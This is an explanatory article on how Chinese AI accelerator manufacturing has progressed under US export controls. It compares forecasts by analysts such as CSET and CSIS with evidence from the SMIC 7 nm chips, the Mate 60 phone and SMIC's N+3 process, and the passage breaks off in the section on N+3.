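# Forecasts of Chinese AI chip progress under export controls, and how they fared

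## How AI chips are made and measured, and what the export controls block

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-selling accelerators, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The telecommunications company Huawei designs Ascend, China's leading domestic line. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of Ascend chips. Since 2019 the United States and several allies have restricted China's purchases of finished accelerators, the machines for making them, the services of foreign factories, and the special memory that accelerators need.

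Officials, analysts and company executives have been predicting the effect of these restrictions from the start. Their predictions are hard to check because neither Huawei nor SMIC regularly publishes how many Ascend chips it makes or what share of them work. Outsiders estimate these figures by taking apart purchased chips, collecting company statements and modeling the supply of parts, so forecasts are often checked against other estimates.

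### The parts of an accelerator

The word "chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of processed silicon, or a package, which is the finished device that goes into a server. According to the research group Epoch AI, an accelerator package holds one or more logic dies, which do the computing, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the logic. Each stack is made of ordinary memory dies. The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon that serves only to carry thousands of very short, dense copper connections between them. A logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. A package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

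A language model works in two phases, and memory speed matters most in the second. While the model reads a prompt (prefill), the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. While the model writes its answer (decode), the chip fetches the model's parameters again and again and does little arithmetic with them each time, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, therefore comes in two versions, with slower memory in the one meant for prefill.

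An accelerator needs all of these parts. Good logic dies are of little use without memory, and a packaging mistake can waste both.

### Printing fine circuits without EUV

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never shipped one to China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometers in the best models. Chinese factories own many of these and can still buy some types.

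In a single exposure, the best DUV machine can print parallel lines roughly 80 nanometers apart. The tightest wiring on a "7 nm" chip needs about half that spacing. Factories can achieve this with multipatterning, which means printing every second line, then shifting the pattern by half a step and printing the lines in between. More passes give even finer lines. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV alone in 2018, before it brought EUV into production, so China already knew this was possible.

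Each extra pass adds cost because it takes machine time, must line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometers, and can introduce a defect. Epoch AI expects that pushing DUV beyond today's processes would lower factory throughput and raise cost and risk.

Names such as "7 nm" refer to a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer match any dimension on the chip. SMIC calls its successive advanced processes N+2, N+3 and N+4. Transistor density is safer to compare than node names. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter and the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin generation at about 224 million.

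### Why large dies are harder than small ones

Yield is the share of dies that work. The simplest model supposes that defects land on the wafer at random, with an average density D per unit of area. The chance that a die of area A catches none of them is then:

yield = exp(−D × A)

Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI works through an example using the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of these dies work, then 0.70 = exp(−D × 137), so the defect density D is about 0.0026 defects per square millimeter, or one defect in every 384 mm². An 800 mm² AI die from the same production line would have 2.1 defects on average, and its yield would be exp(−2.1), or about 12%.

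The difference is larger still in working chips per wafer. A standard wafer is 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring the incomplete dies at the edge, it has room for about 516 phone dies, of which 361 would work, but only 88 AI dies, of which 11 would work.

This is why the Chinese-made 7 nm processor that Huawei put into its Mate 60 phone in 2023 was weak evidence about dies nearly six times as large, though it was good evidence that SMIC could print circuits that fine and get enough small dies to sell.

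The 12% is an illustration and is probably pessimistic. Epoch AI assumed the 70% rather than measuring it. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects than random scatter would. And a flawed AI die is not always scrap. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that Nvidia builds spare circuits into its chips and can blow fuses to switch off a damaged part, so a defect usually reduces performance instead of ruining the whole die.

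Designers can also choose smaller dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. At the defect density in the phone example, the change would raise yield from 18% to 35%. But it also reduces the logic area in each package from about 1,330 mm² to about 800 mm².

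### Measuring computing power: TPP and H100-equivalents

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length (the number of binary digits) of the numbers it operates on. Because arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less precise, the formula gives it less weight. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

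To add up different kinds of chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by the H100's. Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit speed by 1,979 trillion operations per second. If the chip has no 8-bit mode, as with the 910C, it divides the 16-bit speed by 989 trillion. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 8,000 and it counts as about half an H100.

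Both measures are theoretical and leave out memory, the links between chips, and software. Software alone can make a large difference. In a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI thinks H100-equivalents probably overstate the performance of Ascend chips. For decode, however, H100-equivalents can understate it. The version of the 950 with fast memory does half as much arithmetic as an H100 but has comparable memory bandwidth.

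### What the controls block

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, relies on two legal instruments. The Entity List names organizations that nobody may supply with US-controlled goods without a license. The "foreign direct product" rules extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Their reach is wide, since the Bureau presumes in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that any integrated circuit in the world has passed through at least one such tool.

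| Date | Measure | What it blocks or changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei goes on the Entity List | Sales of US chips, software and technology to Huawei without a license |
| May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Foundry access: TSMC stops supplying Huawei that September |
| October 2022 | First controls on China as a whole | Finished chips: the fastest accelerators. Tools: equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced logic or memory |
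| October 2023 | Two revisions | Finished chips: slightly slowed versions made for China. Tools: more types of equipment |
| December 2024 | HBM and equipment rule | Memory: HBM sold separately. Tools: more foreign-made equipment |
| January 2025 | Foundry rule | Foundry access: advanced logic chips for designers nobody has vetted |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Finished chips: a weaker accelerator made for China. Washington relents that summer |
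| January 2026 | New license policy for the H200 class | Finished chips: loosens the controls, with case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Finished chips: supply to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The controls on finished chips have changed the most. The first version covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Government sources told CSIS that officials expected this to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a 2017 Nvidia chip, and thought designing a new chip to fit under the limits would take years. That forecast failed within months. Nvidia used the fuses already on its A100 to slow the links without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. A lightly re-engineered H100 followed as the H800. Both were legal to sell to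 China until the limits changed in October 2023. CSIS could not find an exact count of how many were sold there. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in roughly the year before that change exceeded $9 billion, but that total includes chips with little use in AI.

The US later partly reversed this policy. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials now weigh each application instead of presuming denial. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what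 the maker has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting computing power abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025.

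In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) restricted tools for making three kinds of chips: logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm and below, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. Supplying a factory in China that makes any of these requires a license, and applications to supply Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial. The rule also restricts Americans from personally helping such factories. Officials later found that Chinese firms were still buying equipment produced outside the United States. A December 2024 rule extended US jurisdiction to more of that equipment, with exemptions for exporters in partner countries that can impose their own controls.

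Huawei lost its access to TSMC's factories in 2020, the year after it went on the Entity List. It regained some access through intermediaries that ordered Ascend dies from TSMC on its behalf. A foundry cannot easily tell what a customer's die will become, since the customer may misstate its performance or have another company package it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted data-center chip. The presumption does not apply if the government has approved the designer, or if the designer meets the government's conditions on location and reporting. It also does not apply if the foundry or an approved packaging company packages the chip and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. At 100 million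 transistors per square millimeter, that limit corresponds to 300 mm² of silicon, which is ample for a phone processor but less than half of one large AI die. The same document added controls on parts and software that improve the resolution or alignment of DUV machines, both of which multipatterning depends on.

Memory came under control last, in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, and it restricted any memory stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. Officials set the limit per unit of area because buyers could have avoided a limit per stack by using more, smaller stacks. The rule applies to memory sold on its own. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, the package is subject to the limits for chips instead.

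### Four things that people forecast

Predictions about Chinese chips concern at least four quantities, which people often confuse. The first is the process node, or how fine a process SMIC will be running by a given date. The second is volume, the number of accelerators produced, which depends on wafers, die size, yield, packaging and memory. The third is performance per chip, which depends on design as well as manufacturing, since a designer can make up for an older process by putting more silicon in the package. The fourth is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. Of the four, it is the best indicator of how much AI work a country's own factories can support.

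An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an American firm sold a chip in 2022 that does 1 unit of work per second. In 2026 it sells 6 million chips that do 4 units each, for a total of 24 million, and a Chinese firm sells 2 million chips that do half a unit each, for a total of 1 million. The Chinese chip is half as fast as the American chip of 2022, so it is four years behind or slightly more. The Chinese firm sells a third as many chips as the American firm, but they provide about 4% as much computing power.

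Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are half the speed of an H100 per chip, a lag of about four years, and less than 4% of Nvidia's output of computing power. The speed comes from published specifications, and the lag from comparing those specifications and release dates. The share of output is a model estimate that depends on assumptions about memory supply, smuggling and yield.

The lag in years also depends on which measure of performance is used. The 950 trails the H100 in arithmetic speed, but the version with fast memory roughly equals it in bandwidth, so the lag is longer by the first measure than by the second. The gap in speed can widen even if the lag in years stays the same. If American chips become four times as fast every four years, a chip four years behind is a quarter as fast. If they become eight times as fast every four years, it is an eighth as fast.

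## Predictions up to 2023 and the Mate 60 phone

Before August 2023, most Western forecasts of Chinese chipmaking were about which process node China could reach, and they depended on which machines forecasters thought it would still be able to buy. Forecasters paid much less attention to production volume. When a 7 nm chip from SMIC appeared in a Huawei phone, people who agreed on what it was could still disagree about how much it mattered.

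### What analysts expected from controls on tools

Several early forecasts came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, CSET's Saif Khan (2019) identified lithography machines as the main weak point in China's supply chain. Only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, which factories use for nodes between 45 and 7 nm. Khan reasoned that if China lost access to these, along with EUV and other advanced American and Japanese tools, its factories would eventually be unable to make chips finer than 90 nm, the node for which the Shanghai company SMEE was developing its own machine. He also thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, because it lacked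 experienced engineers, the technology was very complex and the incumbents had a long head start.

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) predicted the effects of a mild policy and a severe one. The mild policy was already in place, as the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's license to ship an EUV machine to China. They expected this to keep Chinese factories from getting beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future. Under the severe policy, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would also withhold the equipment for making chips at 45 nm and below. China's existing machines would then gradually wear out, and its more advanced factories might have to close. Khan and Flynn calculated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted toward advanced chips, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

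A year later, Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, kept the 7 nm ceiling and compared the effects of controls at different nodes. Under a joint control at 16 nm and below, close to the line Washington chose in 2022, China would struggle to maintain the little capacity it had and fail to build more. A control at 5 nm and below would do much less. CSET estimated that the best chips China could still make would then cost less than twice as much as 5 nm chips, compared with five times as much under a 16 nm control. So even if the 7 nm ceiling held, it would not be a severe handicap at first.

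The same paper made two other judgments that became important later. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine and might never succeed, though Khan acknowledged that a surprise was possible. Khan also thought Chinese companies were unlikely to buy machines for a permitted factory and move them to a forbidden one. The machines fill rooms and are easy to damage, their makers usually help install them, and nobody had yet caught a Chinese factory moving machines this way.

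All of these forecasts were conditional, mostly on several governments acting together. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* also warned that if governments restricted AI chips before the tools for making them, the targeted countries would probably invest in their own factories. Washington did something close to this with Huawei. It cut the company off from TSMC in 2020 and did not restrict tools for China as a whole until two years later. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, complained in May 2020 that Huawei was already trying to replace American suppliers, but added that the effort still depended on US technology.

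### What SMIC planned and what Washington intended

In early 2020 SMIC compared its coming N+1 process favorably with rivals' 7 nm, and some publications reported that a 7 nm process was on the way. Gu (2020) wrote in EE Times China, in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, that these reports were wrong and that going straight from 14 nm to 7 nm would have been "an extraordinary leap." That June a Chinese brokerage, Guolian Securities, reported that SMIC planned to process 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in a Shanghai factory called SN2, but gave no date. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (October 2023), which remains one of the fullest accounts of the Mate 60 affair, cites the brokerage's report.

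The US government first tried to stop SMIC at 10 nm. When it put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, it told licensing officers to presume denial for equipment "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, announced the broader aim of keeping as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The October 2022 rule then set the threshold at 16 or 14 nm.

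Analysts soon predicted what the rule would achieve. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by Gregory Allen, describes it as an attempt to put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business and push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached. Allen argued that advanced factories need American spare parts, and American engineers on site to solve problems and repair machines. In his view, the factories at SMIC and at the memory maker YMTC might have to slow down or stop without them. Even if those factories kept running, he thought other Chinese factories were unlikely to match them soon.

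Allen also warned that China had been buying far more equipment than demand justified, and that the consequences of this hoarding were not yet clear. That warning held up better than the forecast, which started from the mistaken assumptions that 14 nm was SMIC's best process and that it had entered mass production in 2022. A year later CSIS reported that SMIC had offered 14 nm commercially in 2019 and was selling 7 nm chips at least three months before the rule came out.

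### A 7 nm chip in a bitcoin miner

The physical evidence for those sales had been public since July 2022, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study their structure, published *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. The firm had examined the processor in a bitcoin mining machine and concluded that SMIC appeared to have made it with 7 nm technology. Manners (2022) reported in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* that the chip had been on sale for a year and that TechInsights thought the process looked like a close copy of TSMC's.

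The date production started is less certain than the teardown's findings. The Register's *China seems to have figured out how to make 7nm chips* (2022) traces it to the website of MinerVa, the chip's designer, which gave July 2021 as the start of mass production. In 2023 CSIS called that date possible, but in 2025 it stated without qualification that 7 nm production at SN2 began that month.

Some specialists doubted that SMIC's process should be called 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared it with TSMC's 10 nm process and found evidence on both sides. SMIC's fins, the raised strips of silicon that form the transistors, were farther apart than TSMC's, while the spacing of the gates and of an important layer of wiring was the same. By those measures, SMIC had made a slightly less dense 10 nm chip. But SMIC had also shrunk its standard cells, the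 small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble a chip. They were six wiring lines tall, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's process. Because the lines were equally spaced in both processes, each SMIC cell was 27% shorter, and more cells fit into the same area. TSMC had reached six lines only at 7 nm, and Samsung only at 5 nm.

TechInsights classified SMIC's process as 7 nm because of its cell size, according to Clarke in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. That seems reasonable, since node names are meant to indicate density. It also means that Gu's 2020 description of N+1 as "sort of akin to 7nm" was fairly accurate. Gu's doubts proved misleading only about how soon SMIC would go further.

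Few people changed their forecasts, partly because the chip was a bitcoin miner, which is easier to make than a phone processor because it does not need dense on-chip memory. TechInsights, quoted in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*, called the miner a low-volume product and a possible stepping stone to a true 7 nm process with that kind of memory. Abt, also writing for TechInsights, said in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* that SMIC's 7 nm capacity was probably very limited because making 7 nm chips without EUV is so hard. SMIC had not advertised the process, so there was no official figure to check this estimate against.

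People who followed SMIC closely were also slow to change their expectations. TechInsights' *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, a newsletter from the same month, said that SMIC had been working on 7 nm since 2018 or 2019 and had scheduled its first trial production for late 2020. It acknowledged that many in the industry had not believed this was commercially feasible. *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, drew a stronger conclusion than most. It described the process as already in mass production and ranked SMIC as the most advanced contract chipmaker after TSMC and Samsung.

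The timing probably mattered as well. The October 2022 rule came less than three months after the teardown, so anyone worried by the chip could expect the new controls to deal with it.

A teardown of the chip could not establish whether SMIC had made it without foreign machines, although the title of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* implies that it had. Abt had explained that TechInsights could see a chip's materials and dimensions but could not identify the tools used to make it. CSIS later reported that every 7 nm factory in the world, including SMIC's, relied on controlled American technology. Its industry sources said that all the Chinese equipment makers together could not supply even a tenth of the types of advanced machine that such a factory needs.

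### The Mate 60

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was responsible for the export controls, was visiting China. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights took the phone apart for Bloomberg News and found that SMIC had made the processor with N+2, the successor to the process used in the bitcoin miner. The die measured 107 mm².

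In late 2018, Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7 nm chips, and TSMC made the chips for both. Losing TSMC as a supplier then nearly ended Huawei's phone business. According to CSIS, the company sold 240 million phones in 2019 and told investors in early 2023 that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. After the Mate 60 launch, it expected to sell about 40 million, half of them with the new chip. Analysts with contacts among its suppliers reported a target of 60 million for 2024, nearly all with Chinese-made processors.

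CSIS judged the design at least as good as the best Western phone chips of the 7 nm generation. HiSilicon had put the 5G modem on the same die as the main processor, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years. But the phone's memory came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating how the company had obtained the parts. Industry officials also told CSIS that HiSilicon had most likely designed the processor with pirated American software.

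The phone surprised Washington. A week after the launch, Sullivan declined to comment on the chip until the government knew more about it. A group of Republican members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed." CSIS found this reaction more surprising than the chip. By July 2023, reports that Huawei would return to 5G phones with a 7 nm processor from SMIC were common enough for Chinese executives to discuss them in public.

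### Had the controls failed?

Chinese state media declared that the phone proved the sanctions ineffective. The claim had some merit when judged against Washington's stated aims. The December 2020 listing was supposed to stop SMIC at 10 nm, and the October 2022 rule was supposed to push it back to processes less advanced than 14 nm. Instead, SMIC had moved from a simple 7 nm chip to a complex one, and in June 2023 it was still taking orders for 14 nm chips.

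The controls could miss an aim and still have an effect. CSIS pointed to YMTC, which had to abandon a planned 232-layer memory chip after the controls, at least for a time. The ban on EUV machines probably had a larger effect. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been ready to ship EUV machines to China in early 2020, and that SMIC had planned to develop a process for them with European research laboratories. Nobody could tell from the phone how far SMIC would have got by 2023 with those machines.

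The dates suggest that SMIC was keeping pace with the leaders but not catching up. Intel began mass production at 14 nm in 2014, and SMIC offered it in 2019. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018, and SMIC's 7 nm phone processor appeared in 2023. Both gaps are five years, and the think tank ITIF (2024) also estimated that SMIC was about five years behind TSMC. CSIS concluded that the gap had shrunk. That is easier to defend if one counts from SMIC's earlier 7 nm chip for a bitcoin miner, which came three years after TSMC's first 7 nm products.

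A better explanation for the phone is that SMIC already owned most of the equipment it needed. CSIS reported that more than 90% of the equipment in a 14 nm factory can sometimes be reused at 7 nm. The 2020 rule against equipment "uniquely required" for advanced nodes therefore covered very little besides EUV machines, which American companies do not sell. Suppliers pointed this out in their license applications, and the Commerce Department often agreed. Reuters reported that the department approved 188 licenses to supply SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. Approvals for SMIC's most advanced factories mostly stopped after August 2021, according to CSIS's sources, but SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020.

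The October 2022 rule left another gap, because Japan and the Netherlands, the main suppliers outside the United States, were slow to adopt their own controls. Japan's took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and Dutch companies could deliver machines already under license until January 2024. A Financial Times analysis of customs data found that China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

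Before the phone came out, TSMC had shown in 2018 that DUV was enough for 7 nm, SMIC had announced its plans, and the bitcoin miner had shown that those plans were advancing. Still, the phone was not fully predictable. Owning the tools did not guarantee that SMIC could use them well enough to sell a complex chip, and experienced people in the industry had doubted that it could. CSIS thought SMIC lacked skill and practice more than machines in 2021. It also reported that foreigners had given SMIC significant technical advice before and after October 2022, though Americans had to stop.

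In 2023 SemiAnalysis gave a harsher version of this explanation. Citing rumors from China, it accused SMIC of buying tools for 28 nm production and using them at 7 nm. No one produced proof, though some of CSIS's industry sources called illegal diversion of parts and materials rampant. Others flatly denied that anyone was diverting whole machines.

CSIS's sources reported in 2025 that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools after promising to make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. SMIC obtained the machines they had not used, along with others from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. The parties negotiated the sale in late 2024, after the phone's release, and completed it in early 2025. If this account is right, Khan was wrong in 2021 to consider such transfers unlikely.

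### Whether SMIC could produce "at scale"

Raimondo gave the government's main answer on September 19, 2023, when she told a House committee that the United States had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale." She did not define "at scale," and whether China could do it depends on the kind of chip.

SMIC published no output figures for N+2. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month at its two advanced Shanghai factories and was using about a third of that capacity for 7 nm. CSIS assumed that each wafer held 550 phone processors, and its sources put the yield at roughly 50%. These figures give about 3.2 million working processors a month, or 38 million a year. Huawei expected to sell roughly 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023, so SMIC could probably supply enough processors. It would have needed more wafers or a better yield to meet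 the reported target of 60 million for 2024.

If the source was right, SMIC was already producing phone chips at scale or soon would be. Raimondo may have been correct that her department had no evidence of this, but many people took her statement as reassurance that SMIC's capacity was limited, and there was little evidence for that.

SMIC was getting about two-thirds as many good chips from a wafer as TSMC did in 2017, when TSMC's early 7 nm production had a yield of 76%. A low yield can make a product unprofitable, but production can continue if the state is willing to cover the losses. CSIS estimated that 35,000 wafers a month at $10,000 each would cost $4.2 billion a year, a small sum next to the more than $100 billion Beijing had already committed to chip self-sufficiency.

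Yield estimates for SMIC's 7 nm chips vary widely, partly because they refer to different chips. In early 2025 CSIS put yields at 50% to 70% for Huawei's phone processors and about 20% for the much larger Ascend 910B die. The Financial Times reported around 40% for SMIC's AI chips. CSIS's sources disputed that figure, and CSIS suggested it might include chips that worked at reduced performance. All these figures come from unnamed industry sources.

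These yield figures are at least roughly compatible. If defects fell completely at random, a yield of 50% on a 107 mm² die would imply just over 1% on the 910B's 665 mm² die, and a yield of 70% would imply 11%. The reported 20% is higher, as expected, because the random model underestimates yields on large dies. By comparison, about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies had no defects when it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020.

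Making AI chips "at scale" was much harder than making phone processors. A wafer provides 275 phone processors at a 50% yield, but only about 16 fully working 910B dies at a 20% yield. A million of those dies would use as many wafers as 17 million phone processors, and Huawei wanted both. In October 2023 CSIS suggested that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year, even at low yields, if it gave them its whole planned 7 nm capacity. At 16 working dies per wafer, 35,000 wafers a month would give 6.7 million a year.

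The planned capacity was also late. CSIS had expected SMIC to reach 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm soon after the phone's launch, but by early 2025 CSIS put the actual figure at 20,000. SMIC had bought enough lithography machines before the Dutch controls to make 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below, but it lacked American equipment for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers of a chip. The shortage of inspection tools also made it harder to improve the yield. The controls did not stop N+2, but they limited how much SMIC could produce with it, at least until the transfer of equipment in early 2025.

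This supports a narrower version of Raimondo's point, that a phone with a small processor did not show SMIC could supply AI data centers. Two days before the launch, the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company and Huawei partner, had claimed that Huawei's AI chips now matched Nvidia's A100 from 2020. CSIS considered this claim strategically more important than the phone. But it was a partner's claim about performance and did not indicate how many such chips SMIC could make.

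### Which earlier forecasts survived

The Mate 60 disproved fewer forecasts than the reaction in Washington might suggest. Several of the boldest were conditional on controls that did not yet exist in August 2023, or were about a technology the phone did not use.

| Forecast | Source | After the phone |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC could not make 7 nm chips commercially | A common industry view before July 2022, according to TechInsights | Refuted, though whether the chips were profitable remained unknown |
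| Without American parts and service, SMIC's advanced lines might slow or stop | CSIS, October 2022 | Refuted for the first ten months |
| Joint controls at 16 nm would freeze or shrink China's advanced capacity | Khan, January 2021 | Not yet tested, because the Japanese and Dutch controls had barely begun. The later growth in 7 nm output counts against it |
| Without any advanced foreign tools, China would fall back to 90 nm at best | Khan, December 2019 | Not tested, because China kept its existing tools and could still buy some types |
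| China would not have a commercial EUV machine for at least a decade | Khan, January 2021 | Unaffected, since SMIC used DUV |
| Without EUV, China would not get beyond 7 nm | Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Left standing |
| Restricting chips before tools would lead the target to build its own capacity | CSET | Supported by Huawei's turn to SMIC |

Khan's forecast about joint controls is the hardest to judge. If CSIS's figures are right, SMIC's 7 nm output grew rather than freezing or shrinking after all three governments had imposed controls, from about 12,000 wafers a month in late 2023 to 20,000 in early 2025. But SMIC was still using machines that Chinese companies had bought earlier, and Khan had expected existing equipment to take years to fall into disrepair.

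SMIC had already reached 7 nm, so the forecast of a 7 nm ceiling was now the one most likely to be tested early. According to a Chinese analyst cited by CSIS, SMIC still planned in September 2022 to pursue 5 nm production at SN2 without EUV. No major chipmaker had ever mass-produced 5 nm chips that way.

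## Predictions of 5 nm production, 2024 to 2026

In early February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC would start mass-producing 5 nm chips for Huawei, possibly before the end of the year. Its sources were two people with knowledge of the plan (Tom's Hardware, *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*). Van Gerven's *China gears up for 5nm production* reported that SMIC had set up new production lines in Shanghai with equipment shipped before the export restrictions took effect. The first chip would be a phone processor. If it succeeded, SMIC might use the same process for a future AI accelerator, the Ascend 920 (Tech Wire Asia, 2024).

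The forecast seemed reasonable six months after the Mate 60 came out. SMIC clearly knew how to use the foreign tools it had. It had made the phone's 7 nm processor with machines from the California companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, as Koc and Hawkins reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (2024). The trade site Telecoms.com was more doubtful, and in *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024) it suspected that the newspaper's sources had an interest in how advanced Chinese chipmaking appeared.

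### The next processors

SMIC missed the predicted date for 5 nm production. Huawei's 2024 phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and the Mate 70's Kirin 9020, used the same N+2 process as the Mate 60 chip, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026) in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*. They had not taken a 9020 apart and relied on another firm's photographs of the die. In May 2025 Huawei launched a folding laptop with the Kirin X90 processor, and people again speculated about 5 nm. TechInsights examined the chip and reported in June that it was another 7 nm chip made on N+2. The firm concluded that SMIC probably did not yet have a 5 nm-equivalent process that it could run at scale.

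A new process finally appeared in the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, in November 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as N+3. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that Huawei's top phone chip of 2026, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks two dies, one made on N+3 and the other on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed those two processes.

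The newspaper's sources were right that the phone chip would come before the AI chip. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950's logic dies are made on N+3, and one version of the chip was in mass production by early 2026, a few months after the phone chip. But N+3 arrived almost a year after the end of 2024. If N+3 counts as a 5 nm process, the forecast came true late. If not, it had still not come true in December 2026.

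### What N+3 is

N+3 is SMIC's third version of its 7 nm technology. To see how it differs from a process that uses better equipment, Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an EUV-based refinement of its own 7 nm process. They measured both under an electron microscope.

The area of a standard cell depends on its height and on the distance between neighboring gates. In N+3 the cells are 228 nm tall and the gates are 57 nm apart. Both lengths are about 9.5% shorter than in N+2, so a cell takes up 18% less area and about 22% more cells fit on a die. SMIC achieved this partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side, which makes the cell shorter. TSMC does not do this in N6.

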